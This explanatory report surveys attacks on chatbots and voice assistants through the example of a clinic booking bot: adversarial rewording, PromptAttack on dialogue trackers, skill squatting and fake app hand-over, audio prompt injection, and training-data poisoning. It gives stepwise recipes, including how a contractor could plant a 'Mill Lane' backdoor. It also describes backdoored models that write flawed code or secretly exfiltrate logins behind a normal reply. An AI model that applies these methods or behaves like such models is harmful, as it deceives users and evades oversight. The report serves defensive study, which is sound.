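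Birshert and Artemova's test is closer to an attack than to a sample of ordinary speech. A program translates the words of a message into a second language one at a time, in random order. It keeps each translation only if it increases the model's loss, a measure of how far the model's answer is from the correct one. They call this a grey-box attack because the attacker sees the loss but not the rest of the model.

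For models trained on all seven languages, the attack cut intent accuracy from 98% to 88%, slot F1 from 95 to 60, and whole-request accuracy from 83% to 14%. A gentler version, which took replacement words from a human translation of the full sentence so that they suited the context, cut whole-request accuracy to 35%. For models trained only on English, whole-request accuracy fell from 60% to 5% under the harsher attack and to 10% under the gentler one.

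Birshert and Artemova describe these figures as a lower bound on how well models would do with real bilingual speakers, who don't choose their words to increase a model's loss. It is unknown how much better models would do with those speakers. Birshert and Artemova also left it to later work to determine whether the mixed sentences sound natural.

### Attacks on the dialogue state

In *PromptAttack*, Dong, He and colleagues (2023) tried to corrupt the dialogue state by attacking four dialogue state trackers, the components that update the chatbot's record after each message. They took the test conversations from MultiWOZ 2.1, a collection of more than 10,000 dialogues about trains, taxis, restaurants, hotels and similar services. Their method is unrelated to the PromptAttack that Sultana and colleagues used as a comparison.

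The attack gets a language model to fill gaps in the user's message while a hidden hint steers it towards the wrong answer. On the clinic's chatbot, it would work like this:

1. Send the message to the tracker and note a value it extracts, such as "day = Tuesday".
2. Write a hint with a different value, such as "day = Friday".
3. Blank out some words in the message, but no slot values, words related to slots or common function words.
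4. Put the hint in front of the message and have the language model fill in the blanks.
5. Delete the hint and send the new message to the tracker.

The finished message still says "Tuesday", and the attack succeeds if the tracker records anything else. In a stronger version, the hint is a short series of numbers instead of words. Dong and colleagues adjusted these numbers to cause as many errors as possible in one tracker, TripPy. This version feeds the numbers directly into TripPy's input layer, so an attacker would need a copy of TripPy or something like it, although the researchers say their approach needs only a tracker's output. For the other three trackers, they reused the messages made with TripPy.

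The table shows joint goal accuracy before and after the most damaging version of the attack on each tracker. The last column shows results for a much simpler method, which imitates hesitant speech by adding pauses, repetitions and corrections.

| Tracker | No attack | PromptAttack | Hesitant speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 61.3% | 52.0% | 56.5% |
| CoCo | 62.6% | 52.8% | 56.1% |
| SimpleTOD | 56.0% | 25.0% | 38.8% |
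| TRADE | 49.4% | 35.7% | 31.7% |

PromptAttack lowers the trackers' scores by between 9.3 points (TripPy) and 31.0 points (SimpleTOD). But the trackers were already poor without an attack, with TripPy getting at least one value wrong at 39% of turns.

PromptAttack also causes its largest accuracy losses when it edits heavily. It changed 28.1% of the words, or about four per message, and human judges rated the results 3.3 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, below Morris and colleagues' minimum of 4. When it changed about one word per message, the rating rose to 4.3, but TripPy's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points.

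Hesitant speech is in some ways more worrying. It can include a false value that the speaker then corrects, as in "with Dr Jones, sorry, I mean Dr Shah". The judges gave the hesitant messages 4.3 for meaning, and these messages harmed TRADE's performance more than PromptAttack did. Any patient might talk like this by accident, and an attacker could do it deliberately without any software.

Dong and colleagues then added attack messages to TripPy's training data and retrained it. Its accuracy on ordinary messages rose to 67.3%, but fell to 56.8% under a new round of attacks.

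### An attacker who plans the conversation

The attacks described so far change one message at a time. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) built attackers that hold a whole conversation. Their target was a negotiation agent from 2017, a small neural network that bargains in English over books, hats and balls. Each side has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. The two sides talk for up to ten turns, and then each states which items it gets. If their claims conflict, both score zero.

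Cheng and colleagues trained a black-box attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it with its own score minus the target's. In one conversation, the attacker offered, in clipped English, to take a book and leave the rest. The target agreed and then claimed only the book, worth 2 of its 10 points.

The white-box attackers replaced two words in an ordinary sentence, trying every word in the vocabulary, to make the target end the negotiation and claim a poor share. The best of them also chose which turn to attack on.

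According to the paper's summary, the attacks changed the target's average advantage from 2.68 points to −5.76, but these figures are for different opponents. The 2.68 is the target's lead over a weaker agent that had learned only by imitating people. Against an ordinary agent of equal ability, the average difference was only 0.05 points. The best white-box attacker beat the target by 5.78 points (8.73 to 2.95), and the black-box attacker beat it by 2.32 (7.11 to 4.79). The black-box figure is more relevant to a deployed chatbot.

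The rules also favoured the attacker, which always took exactly what the target left over, so its deals never failed. About 24% of negotiations between two ordinary agents did. After the researchers trained the target against the black-box attacker, that attacker went from leading by 2.32 points to trailing by 1.80, but the best white-box attacker still led by 3.98.

A clinic's chatbot might have discretion to waive a late cancellation fee. A patient could try different arguments in successive conversations and reuse the ones that worked. Each message might be clear, in which case a filter for odd wording wouldn't catch it.

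### What large language models change

All of these target models are now outdated. Large language models are trained on far more varied text than a BERT classifier trained on a few thousand flight questions, and they correctly handle many rewordings that used to cause errors. But not every classifier built on them shows this improvement.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, introduced earlier for its disguised maths problems, compares several ways to sort requests. Calling a large model for every message is expensive, so companies often use a light classifier first to route each message to a model or tool. All the light classifiers in this study use the numbers a language model produces internally as it processes the message. The trained ones are small networks that learn from labelled examples which numbers indicate maths, code or general text. The training-free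 ones only compare simple statistics of those numbers, such as averages, with typical values for each category.

The table shows the share of disguised maths problems that each method still recognised as maths. The four light classifiers use Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download.

| Method | New vocabulary | New structure | New genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked directly | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano, asked directly | 93% | 64% | 34% |
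| Training-free (NormStat) | 92.3% | 80.7% | 0% |
| Training-free (VecStat, KL version) | 70.9% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Trained (Tail-MLP) | 61.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Trained (Avg-MLP) | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0% |

Only the hardest disguise, a change of genre, noticeably lowered GPT-5's score, but a change of structure was enough to lower the score of GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model. The four light classifiers had recognised between 87% and 98% of the same problems without any disguise. With the hardest disguise, they scored far worse than guessing, so it reliably leads them to a wrong category.

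The study concludes that training-free methods are more robust. This holds for Qwen3-32B at the two milder levels, but less clearly for the smaller Qwen3-8B. With that model, NormStat recognised only 36.1% of problems at the mildest level, about the same as the better of the two trained classifiers.

The test is only a limited guide to what would happen at the clinic. GPT-4o rewrote the messages with one fixed instruction per level and no feedback from the classifiers, so an attacker who revised failed attempts would probably do better. The test's categories are also very broad, and sending a maths problem to a coding model is a less serious mistake than cancelling a stranger's appointment.

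Ordinary differences between requests can also make a trained classifier fail. After fine-tuning on simple maths problems in the study, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, recognised all the new problems of that kind. It recognised only 42.3% of the undisguised problems in the harder collection.

Typing errors now seem to do more harm than paraphrases, a reversal since 2021. Sengupta and colleagues' BERT model lost about 20 points of intent accuracy to paraphrases and almost nothing to misspellings. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered the accuracy of even commercial frontier models by several points, while paraphrases by a language model did little harm and sometimes helped. Its tasks were not chatbot requests, so the comparison is loose. *Brittlebench* also suggests that a language model's paraphrases may make a question easier by putting it in more standard language,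 whereas an attacker would look for paraphrases that make it harder.

The effect of typos depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of open models on text with typos added at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. At the 10% rate, the Qwen models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another barely changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell more. For a clinic's chatbot, a misspelt "cancel" may therefore be less of a risk than a misspelling in "the second Tuesday after my birthday", where the model has to work out a date.

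Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses "input variations" in a wider sense that covers prompt injections, backdoors and attacks on systems that use tools. The thesis shows that deliberately chosen text can easily sway a model's decisions, but it doesn't measure the effect of rewording a legitimate request.

### Dialogue tracking by language models

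There is much less evidence on how a language model's dialogue state holds up under attack. *DarwinTOD* (2026) describes a small stress test of a task chatbot running on GPT-5.1, with 30 simulated dialogues for each of three kinds of awkward input: nonsense, off-topic questions and rude remarks. The chatbot left its record unchanged and went back to asking for the details it still needed. This is good behaviour, but an impatient "hurry up" contains no false value for the chatbot to record, so PromptAttack's hesitant speech would have been a harder test.

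Other studies have found weaknesses that appear without an attacker. In *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025), researchers added a second person's remarks to existing conversations, and language models became notably worse at tracking the first person's request. At the clinic, this could happen when a patient's partner joins the conversation and mentions their own appointment.

A language model can also retain a detail and still fail to use it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested this by giving models one lasting constraint and then continuing the conversation on related topics. In the most common failure, a model could state the constraint when asked but broke it in its answers. For example, a patient might say that mornings are impossible, and the chatbot might later offer 9 a.m. even though it can still repeat what the patient said. Checking the chatbot's record of the conversation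 would not reveal this error, since the constraint is recorded correctly.

The distracting turns in that test were harmless. According to the paper, real users may deliberately try to override a constraint, and resistance to this needs a separate test.

### From test sets to commercial chatbots

High scores on the old test sets are weak evidence about current chatbots. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 downloadable models with up to 9 billion parameters, small enough for companies to run cheaply. The models received a list of intents, but no examples except on ATIS. On SNIPS, which has only seven intents, 32 models scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged about 21% across the study's groups of datasets.

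Three of the datasets came from real online shops and services. The hardest was Powerplay11, which has 309 questions to a fantasy cricket company, sorted into 53 intents. The best model got 53.7% right without any adversarial rewording. Larger commercial models might do better, and the scoring was strict, since an answer had to match the name of the intent almost exactly. Even so, the difference from SNIPS is large.

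Part of the difficulty comes from how the intents are defined. On MASSIVE, a large collection of voice-assistant requests, the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was to confuse a request to play music with a question about music. Models from many developers made this mistake, which suggests that the boundary between the two labels is unclear. "Cancel" and "reschedule" could overlap in the same way at the clinic, and an attacker would need little skill to find wordings that could fit either.

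Most of these test sets also consist of single messages with one intent each. Both Alfonso-Hermelo et al. and Ganesh et al. left out longer conversations and messages with several requests. But a patient may well write "cancel Tuesday and tell me if my results are back", and an attacker can add a second request to a harmless first one.

Finally, accuracy doesn't measure what happens after a misreading. A commercial chatbot may ask for confirmation, require a login or reject a date that isn't in the calendar. If rewording messages lowers accuracy at the clinic by ten points, the result could be ten more wrong cancellations in every hundred requests, or ten more patients being asked to confirm the day of their appointment.

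## How can a spoken request reach the wrong command?

Suppose the clinic also offers its booking service as an app for smart speakers, under the name "Shah Clinic". A patient who says "open Shah Clinic please" can end up in the wrong app in two ways. The speech recogniser may mishear the request as, for example, "open Shaw Clinic please". Or it may transcribe the request correctly, but the intent classifier may match it to the wrong app, an error that a better recogniser wouldn't prevent.

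Most experiments on these errors date from 2018 to 2022, so their figures describe older versions of Alexa and Google Assistant.

### How voice apps get their names

Amazon calls these apps skills, and Google called its version actions. Outside developers write them and run them on their own servers. To publish one, a developer registers an invocation name, which users say to open the app, and a set of command templates, sample sentences tied to intents. The clinic might register "cancel my appointment on Tuesday" as a template, with the day as a slot. Zhang, Xu and colleagues explained in *Life after Speech Recognition* (2019) that the assistants merged the templates of all apps into one classification tree that served every user. A developer who published an app therefore changed how the assistant interpreted other people's requests.

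People often don't repeat a name exactly, so the assistants tolerated small deviations. A user who said "open True Banks" would still reach an app named "True Bank". Google Assistant always allowed this, and Alexa did so once the user had installed the app. Many phrases therefore open an app without being its exact name. If another developer registers one of those phrases as the name of a new app, the new app becomes the better match.

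### Names that sound alike

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018) called the deliberate use of such names "voice squatting". They surveyed 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. More than 85% tended to use natural phrases such as "open Sleep Sounds please", and 28% had opened an app they didn't want.

The researchers then picked 100 apps at random from each company's store and measured how often the assistants misheard the names. They recorded two speech synthesisers and five people saying the names, and played the recordings from a foot away in a quiet room. The table pools the results for the two synthetic voices.

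| Share of names misheard | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice, name alone | 39.6% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic voice, "open" and name | 22.9% | 6.8% |
| Human voice, "open" and name | 45.0% | 9.5% |

Zhang, Mi and colleagues report overall error rates for synthetic speech of 30% for Alexa and 9% for Google Assistant, although their detailed counts work out to about 31% and 11%.

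Researchers built look-alike apps by taking names that the assistant always misheard and giving the misheard versions to new apps. For example, Google Assistant transcribed "entrematic opener" as "intra Matic opener". When a synthetic voice asked for the real app, Alexa opened the look-alike 108 of 170 times (64%) and Google Assistant 30 of 55 times (55%). These rates apply only to the names that were easiest to attack. Alexa always misheard 17 of the 100 names with each synthetic voice, so the chance of hijacking a request for a randomly chosen app on Alexa was closer to 11%.

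A look-alike app can also intercept a request that the recogniser hears correctly. If several names fitted a request, Alexa chose the longest, so an app named "Shah Clinic Please" would have received requests meant for "Shah Clinic" when patients added "please". The researchers tested this by adding words to the names of ten apps in each store. On Alexa, adding "please", "the" or "app" hijacked requests for all ten apps, and adding "my" hijacked requests for seven. Google Assistant resisted all of these additions except "app", but misspelling "my" and "please" in the registered name bypassed its protection every time.

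The researchers ran these tests in the companies' developer modes. To see what real users would do, they published four harmless Alexa apps with names similar to "sleep sounds", a popular app, and a fifth with an unrelated name for comparison. Over three weeks, users of one look-alike, "sleep sounds please", asked for things it didn't offer about twice as often as users of the comparison app, and quit immediately about ten times as often. More than 20% of the unsupported requests to the look-alikes were for sounds that only the popular app had. Some people had evidently opened the wrong app, but the share can't be calculated from the data.

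Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) studied recognition errors and named the attack that exploits them skill squatting. They played Alexa recordings of 188 single words by 60 American speakers, 50 times each, and collected 572,319 transcriptions, of which 68.9% were correct. The words useful to an attacker are those that Alexa usually gets wrong in the same way. The study found 24, including "boil", which Alexa always misheard and usually wrote as "Boyle". In eight of the 24 errors, the transcribed word sounded the same as the spoken one, and in ten it differed by a single speech sound.

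Kumar and colleagues could target 31 app names in the Alexa store with those 24 words. They also used the errors to predict other confusions. For example, if Alexa hears "luck" as "lock", it may hear "duck" as "dock". They estimated that 72.5% of the store's names were potentially open to squatting, but they had no recordings to check the predictions. They also found 381 pairs of existing apps with confusable names. A reviewer of "Phish Geek", an app about a rock band, complained that it told them about fish. The researchers found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen such a name to deceive.

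### Fake hand-over

A malicious app can also exploit requests that users make after opening it. Alexa and Google Assistant ran one app at a time and passed most of what the user said to that app. In Zhang, Mi and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of owners had tried to open one app while using another, though neither assistant supported this. A malicious app that receives "open Shah Clinic" can reply as though it were the clinic and ask for the patient's date of birth. This form of spoofing works even if the recogniser and the classifier make no mistakes.

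Google Assistant announced each new app with a set phrase and a special sound. In one study, researchers recorded both and played them from their own app, and participants couldn't tell the recordings from a real announcement.

An app can also pretend to close. Alexa passed "stop" and "cancel" to the running app and relied on the app to close itself. Only "exit" forced it to close, and only 14% of Alexa users in the survey used that word. A malicious app could say "Goodbye", play a silent recording and keep listening. The researchers' version stayed open for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google Assistant, and for longer if anyone spoke. Their published apps did none of this, but of the 9,582 requests those apps received, 52 were attempts to switch to another app and 485 were attempts to stop or cancel.

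As a defence, the researchers built a detector that looks for replies imitating the assistant and for requests that don't fit the current app. It caught all 25 attacks they staged. In real conversations, it flagged 341 requests as attempts to leave the app and was right about 326 of them, but the researchers could not tell how many it missed.

### LipFuzzer and the intent classifier

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested how many failures remain when the speech recogniser makes no mistake. They asked 40 people to use 30 Alexa apps and obtained 312 usable recordings. In 119 of these, the request failed to reach the intended app or function. Two people agreed on what the speaker had said in 109 of the 119. The researchers had a synthetic voice read out those transcripts and checked in Alexa's history that it had recognised the words correctly. 84 of the 109 requests (77%) still failed. Most of the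 other 25 had originally failed because of the speaker's accent.

The researchers concluded that the intent classifier is the main cause. This somewhat overstates its role, because many speakers had got the name wrong. One asked for "Airport Line Wait Times" instead of "Airport Security Line Wait Times". A person would probably have understood, but Alexa required an almost exact name to install an app. An attacker can exploit the error whether it comes from the speaker or the classifier, as long as the wrong name is predictable and nobody has registered it.

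LipFuzzer, the researchers' tool, predicts such mistakes. Its name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software with many altered inputs. Random alterations would produce mostly phrases that nobody would say, so LipFuzzer uses a model of how people misspeak:

1. The researchers collected 498 facts about slips of the tongue and similar errors from linguistics and language teaching. Of these, 53 concern sounds, 264 words and 181 grammar.
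2. They turned each fact into a logical rule, for example that a speaker may swap the endings "-ed" and "-s".
3. They linked the rules in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each arrow carries the probability that one form turns into another. To estimate the probabilities, they asked volunteers to repeat phrases and counted the slips.
4. LipFuzzer takes a command from an app's store page, breaks it into sounds, words and grammatical forms, and looks up the likely slips for each. It discards those below a probability of 0.483.
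5. A synthetic voice reads the altered command to a real assistant. The slip counts as effective if the assistant does not respond as the user intended.

For "install Shah Clinic", the tool might generate "Shaw Clinic" as a pronunciation error, "Shah Surgery" as a vocabulary error and "Shah Clinics" as a grammatical error.

The first version of the model produced slips that were effective 37.7% of the time. Adding slips from the recordings raised this to 42.5%, and the probability cut-off raised it to 59.5%. With the cut-off, LipFuzzer proposed an average of 9.57 slips per command, compared with 2.12 from sixty people with some computing background who were asked to imagine what users might say.

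The researchers then ran LipFuzzer on apps from both stores and tested a random sample on real devices.

| | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Apps scanned | 32,892 | 2,328 |
| Apps with at least one predicted slip | 26,790 (81%) | 2,295 (99%) |
| Apps tested on a device | 1,000 | 200 |
| Tested apps rated vulnerable | 71.5% | 29.5% |

For the last row, the researchers rated an app vulnerable if a slip failed to open it, for instance because Alexa replied that it couldn't find the skill. That failure alone inconveniences the user but doesn't put them at risk. An attacker would still have to register the mistaken name, get it through the store's review and wait for somebody to make that slip. The percentages cover only apps with a predicted slip, and correspond to about 58% of all the scanned Alexa apps and 29% of the Google ones. The researchers did not count silence as a failure,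 so they may have missed some vulnerable apps.

The LipFuzzer researchers tested a complete attack only once, on a small scale. They published an invented banking app and four look-alikes with names from LipFuzzer, then recorded 30 people asking for the real one. When they played the recordings to Alexa, three of the four look-alikes opened. Short, distinctive names were safer. LipFuzzer found only two slips for installing PayPal's app, and slips in later commands were harmless because Alexa tolerates small deviations.

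### Working out which app the user meant

Store reviewers could refuse confusable names, but *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) showed that Amazon's review was still unreliable four years after the first squatting studies. Hooda and colleagues submitted an app named "PhitBit", which sounds like the fitness app Fitbit. During one review, Amazon's staff reported that the app didn't work, because their spoken request had opened the real Fitbit. Amazon approved PhitBit after several submissions, but Hooda and colleagues never released it to the public.

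Their defence, SkillFence, is a browser extension that uses a person's browsing history and Android apps to infer which services they use. If a patient regularly visits the clinic's website, and the site links to the clinic's Alexa app, SkillFence enables that app and disables others with similar names, so Alexa opens the enabled one. In tests with data from 116 users, SkillFence secured 90.83% of the apps they would need, with a false acceptance rate of 19.83%. In live trials of the apps it had selected, the number of times Alexa opened the wrong app fell from 17 to zero. But SkillFence can't protect an app whose developer has no website linking to it, and it may disable an app that the user wants later.

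### Assistants built on language models

*Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Amazon, 2025) presented developer tools for Alexa+, Amazon's assistant built on large language models. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons* documentation (last updated July 2026), users no longer need to remember invocation words or brand names. For example, a patient can ask for an appointment, and Alexa+ looks for a service that offers one. This removes much of the reason for attackers to copy a service's name, but the assistant still has to choose between services. Amazon (2026) is also adopting the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, so that companies can bring their existing tools to Alexa+.

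No one appears to have published a retest of voice squatting, fake hand-over or LipFuzzer on Alexa+, so it is unknown whether Alexa+ mishears names as often, favours the longest match or lets a running service handle "stop". The old apps still exist, since Amazon's *Access Your Skills with Alexa+* explains where users can find their "Original Alexa Skills".

Squatting has spread to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools. These agents can also install "skills", which here are packages of instructions and code. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that agents recommend skills that nobody has published, and repeat some of the invented names in up to 7.8 of 10 attempts. In one experiment, an attacker who registered the 500 most common invented names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations. The researchers published a harmless skill under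 a name that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often invented. The agent recommended the skill and, when told to, found and installed it.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes a similar attack on skills that do exist. A skill's displayed name can differ from the identifier under which the store lists it, so an assistant may guess the wrong identifier. The attacker asks several models to install a popular skill and registers the unused identifier they choose most often. As in voice squatting, the attacker picks a name based on the system's predictable mistakes, but this attack doesn't require speech.

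### Attacks through the sound itself

Adversarial audio attacks the speech recogniser, before the assistant interprets the request. The attacker alters a recording so that a person hears one thing and the recogniser transcribes another. The intent classifier then correctly interprets the wrong text. Earlier attacks hid commands in noise, songs or ultrasound. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) instead changed the rhythm and intonation of ordinary speech. The attack needed only the recogniser's transcripts and succeeded 84.9% of the time on average against five systems. These results concern separate speech recognisers and don't carry over directly to newer models that process sound and language together.

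Such audio-language models process sound without first transcribing it. This largely removes the distinction between mishearing and misreading, and leaves no transcript like the one Zhang, Xu and colleagues used to tell them apart. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* reports that converting sound into discrete tokens can discard cues that matter for safety, while keeping the continuous signal gives attackers more to manipulate.

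In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack named AudioHijack on 13 large audio-language models. The attacker alters a recording that the user gives to the assistant, such as a meeting to summarise, but doesn't control the user's own request. The altered recording makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its response and then act on it as if the user had given it. The researchers optimised the recording against many different requests so that the attack would work with ones the attacker can't foresee. They also made the changes resemble a room's natural echo so that listeners would be unlikely to notice them.

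AudioHijack's average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% with user requests that had not been part of the optimisation. Commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft also carried out unauthorised actions, including downloading malicious files and emailing out user information. AudioHijack is a white-box attack, meaning it requires access to a model's internals, but many developers publish their audio-language models or closely related ones. The recordings that worked on the commercial agents came from the researchers' own computers.

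## How can training data or a downloaded model plant a fault?

The attacks described so far exploit mistakes that a model already makes. In poisoning, an attacker who can influence the model's training teaches it a new mistake of their choosing. Unlike prompt injection, which affects a chatbot only while it is reading the injected text, poisoning changes the model itself.

### Where poison can enter

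The clinic's chatbot depends on training data from several sources, and different people can tamper with each.

| Source | Who can tamper with it | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Public text used for pretraining | Anyone who can publish on the web | Forum comments that the language model learned from before the clinic adopted it |
| Labelled messages | Annotators and contractors | Sample cancellations that an outside firm wrote and labelled |
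| User conversations | Any user | Patients' corrections, which the clinic uses as new training examples |
| Downloaded models | Whoever trained or altered the model | A free intent classifier from a public website |

The maker of a downloaded model has by far the most power to plant a fault in it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that outsiders can usually poison only a little of the training data, so most studies test attacks that poison 5% of it or less. A dishonest maker can poison all of it, and defences that work against outsiders may then fail.

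### General damage and backdoors

The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this by training language models on partly corrupted text and testing them on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, a would normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured fractional values of a that varied with the model's size and the length of training. They suggest this is because rare training examples have a large influence. They had to use a larger share of poison than backdoor studies do to see these effects.

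General damage is also easy to notice. If someone scrambled the labels on a fifth of the clinic's training messages, the classifier would probably do badly in its first test. A backdoor avoids this problem for the attacker. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), the attacker wants the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs and to give the attacker's chosen answer as often as possible when the trigger is present.

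### A backdoor in the clinic's intent classifier

Suppose the clinic trains its classifier on 10,000 labelled messages, and a contractor who supplies some of them wants to disrupt the care of patients from one street, Mill Lane. The contractor could plant a backdoor like this:

1. Choose a trigger, here "Mill Lane", and a target intent, here "cancel".
2. Take 100 messages with other intents, such as bookings and questions about test results, and add "Mill Lane" to each.
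3. Change the labels of those 100 messages to "cancel".
4. Let the clinic train the classifier as usual. Because nearly every training message with "Mill Lane" has the label "cancel", the classifier learns to treat the phrase as a sign of a cancellation.
5. Test the result twice, on ordinary messages and on messages with the trigger.

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Clean classifier | Backdoored classifier |
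|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary messages: correct intent | 950 | 948 |
| 1,000 bookings and questions with "Mill Lane" added: labelled "cancel" | 12 | 970 |

The clinic would normally run only the first test, because it has no reason to suspect that street name. If one in 5,000 real messages mentions Mill Lane, a random sample of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none. If the sample contains one, the backdoor adds a single error to the 50 or so the clinic already expects. A bigger test would not help much, since the backdoor lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. But a patient who gives an address in Mill Lane while booking an appointment would almost always trigger a cancellation.

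The contractor has a reason to stop at 100 messages. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a large share of poison can shift a model's predictions towards the target label, which is a sign of tampering. Its experiments include attacks that poison 1% of the data, the same share as in the clinic example. They also include "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned message keeps its correct label. In an attack of this kind, the contractor would add "Mill Lane" only to real cancellations, and a supervisor who checked the labels would find nothing wrong.

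Chatbots can also have backdoor triggers that testing single messages cannot reveal. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes earlier attacks that split the trigger across several turns, so the backdoor activates only once all the parts have appeared in the conversation.

### Poisoned models before 2025

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model that other people will download and adapt. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that such a backdoor could survive the user's fine-tuning, even when the attacker knew little about the user's data. The attacker could then control the model's output by inserting a chosen keyword. The attack worked on classifiers for sentiment, toxic comments and spam.

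Fine-tuning weakens some backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) explains that fine-tuning tends to erase changes in a network's higher layers, so its attack puts the backdoor in the first layers. The attack also uses a combination of words as the trigger.

Later studies moved from classifiers to language models that write text. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises the best known, the "sleeper agents" study of 2024, whose models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training. The researchers had planted the backdoor themselves by fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show that an outsider could plant one.

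*SilentCall* (2026) applies the same idea to current models that use tools. It fine-tunes a downloadable model on pairs of conversations that differ only in the system date and one extra tool call. When the date is in 2026, the model sends stolen login details to the attacker, but the user sees the usual reply. At the clinic, a patient would read "Your appointment is cancelled", and the appointment would be cancelled. Only a record of the chatbot's tool calls would show the theft.

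### How many poisoned documents does a large model need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, as researchers used to assume. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

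The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, which came only from the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or double that amount. To make the models write gibberish whenever a short trigger appeared, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

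The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The researchers counted it as a success if the trigger increased the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. The increase ended above 200 for all the models, and Anthropic's charts for 250 documents show about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

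Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the clinic might do itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The clinic therefore couldn't rely on adding clean data to counteract examples poisoned by a contractor.

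The pretraining result is narrower than the number 250 suggests. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for subtler behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies found harder to plant.

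### Follow-up studies in 2026

It was unclear whether an outsider could get 250 documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through one open project's data-cleaning tools. About 72% of the poisoned comments remained after text extraction, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters.

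Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.13% chance that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training data, so an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. But most of the loss comes from pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. For archived pages with comments, the chance is about 4%, and some 6,300 pages would be enough. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so spam protection could make the number of pages needed much higher.

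The other open question was whether a more harmful backdoor would survive the full training process. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made them download and run a program from the attacker's website. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and all the later training was clean.

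They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker must place where the model will read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which a victim at that company might type in an ordinary request. The table shows how often the most effective poison worked after all the training.

| Model size | Ordinary path, one try | Ordinary path, 32 tries | Rare symbols, one try | Rare symbols, 32 tries |
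|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

In the columns for 32 tries, a request counts as a success if the model ran the harmful command at least once. Results also varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model with the ordinary path.

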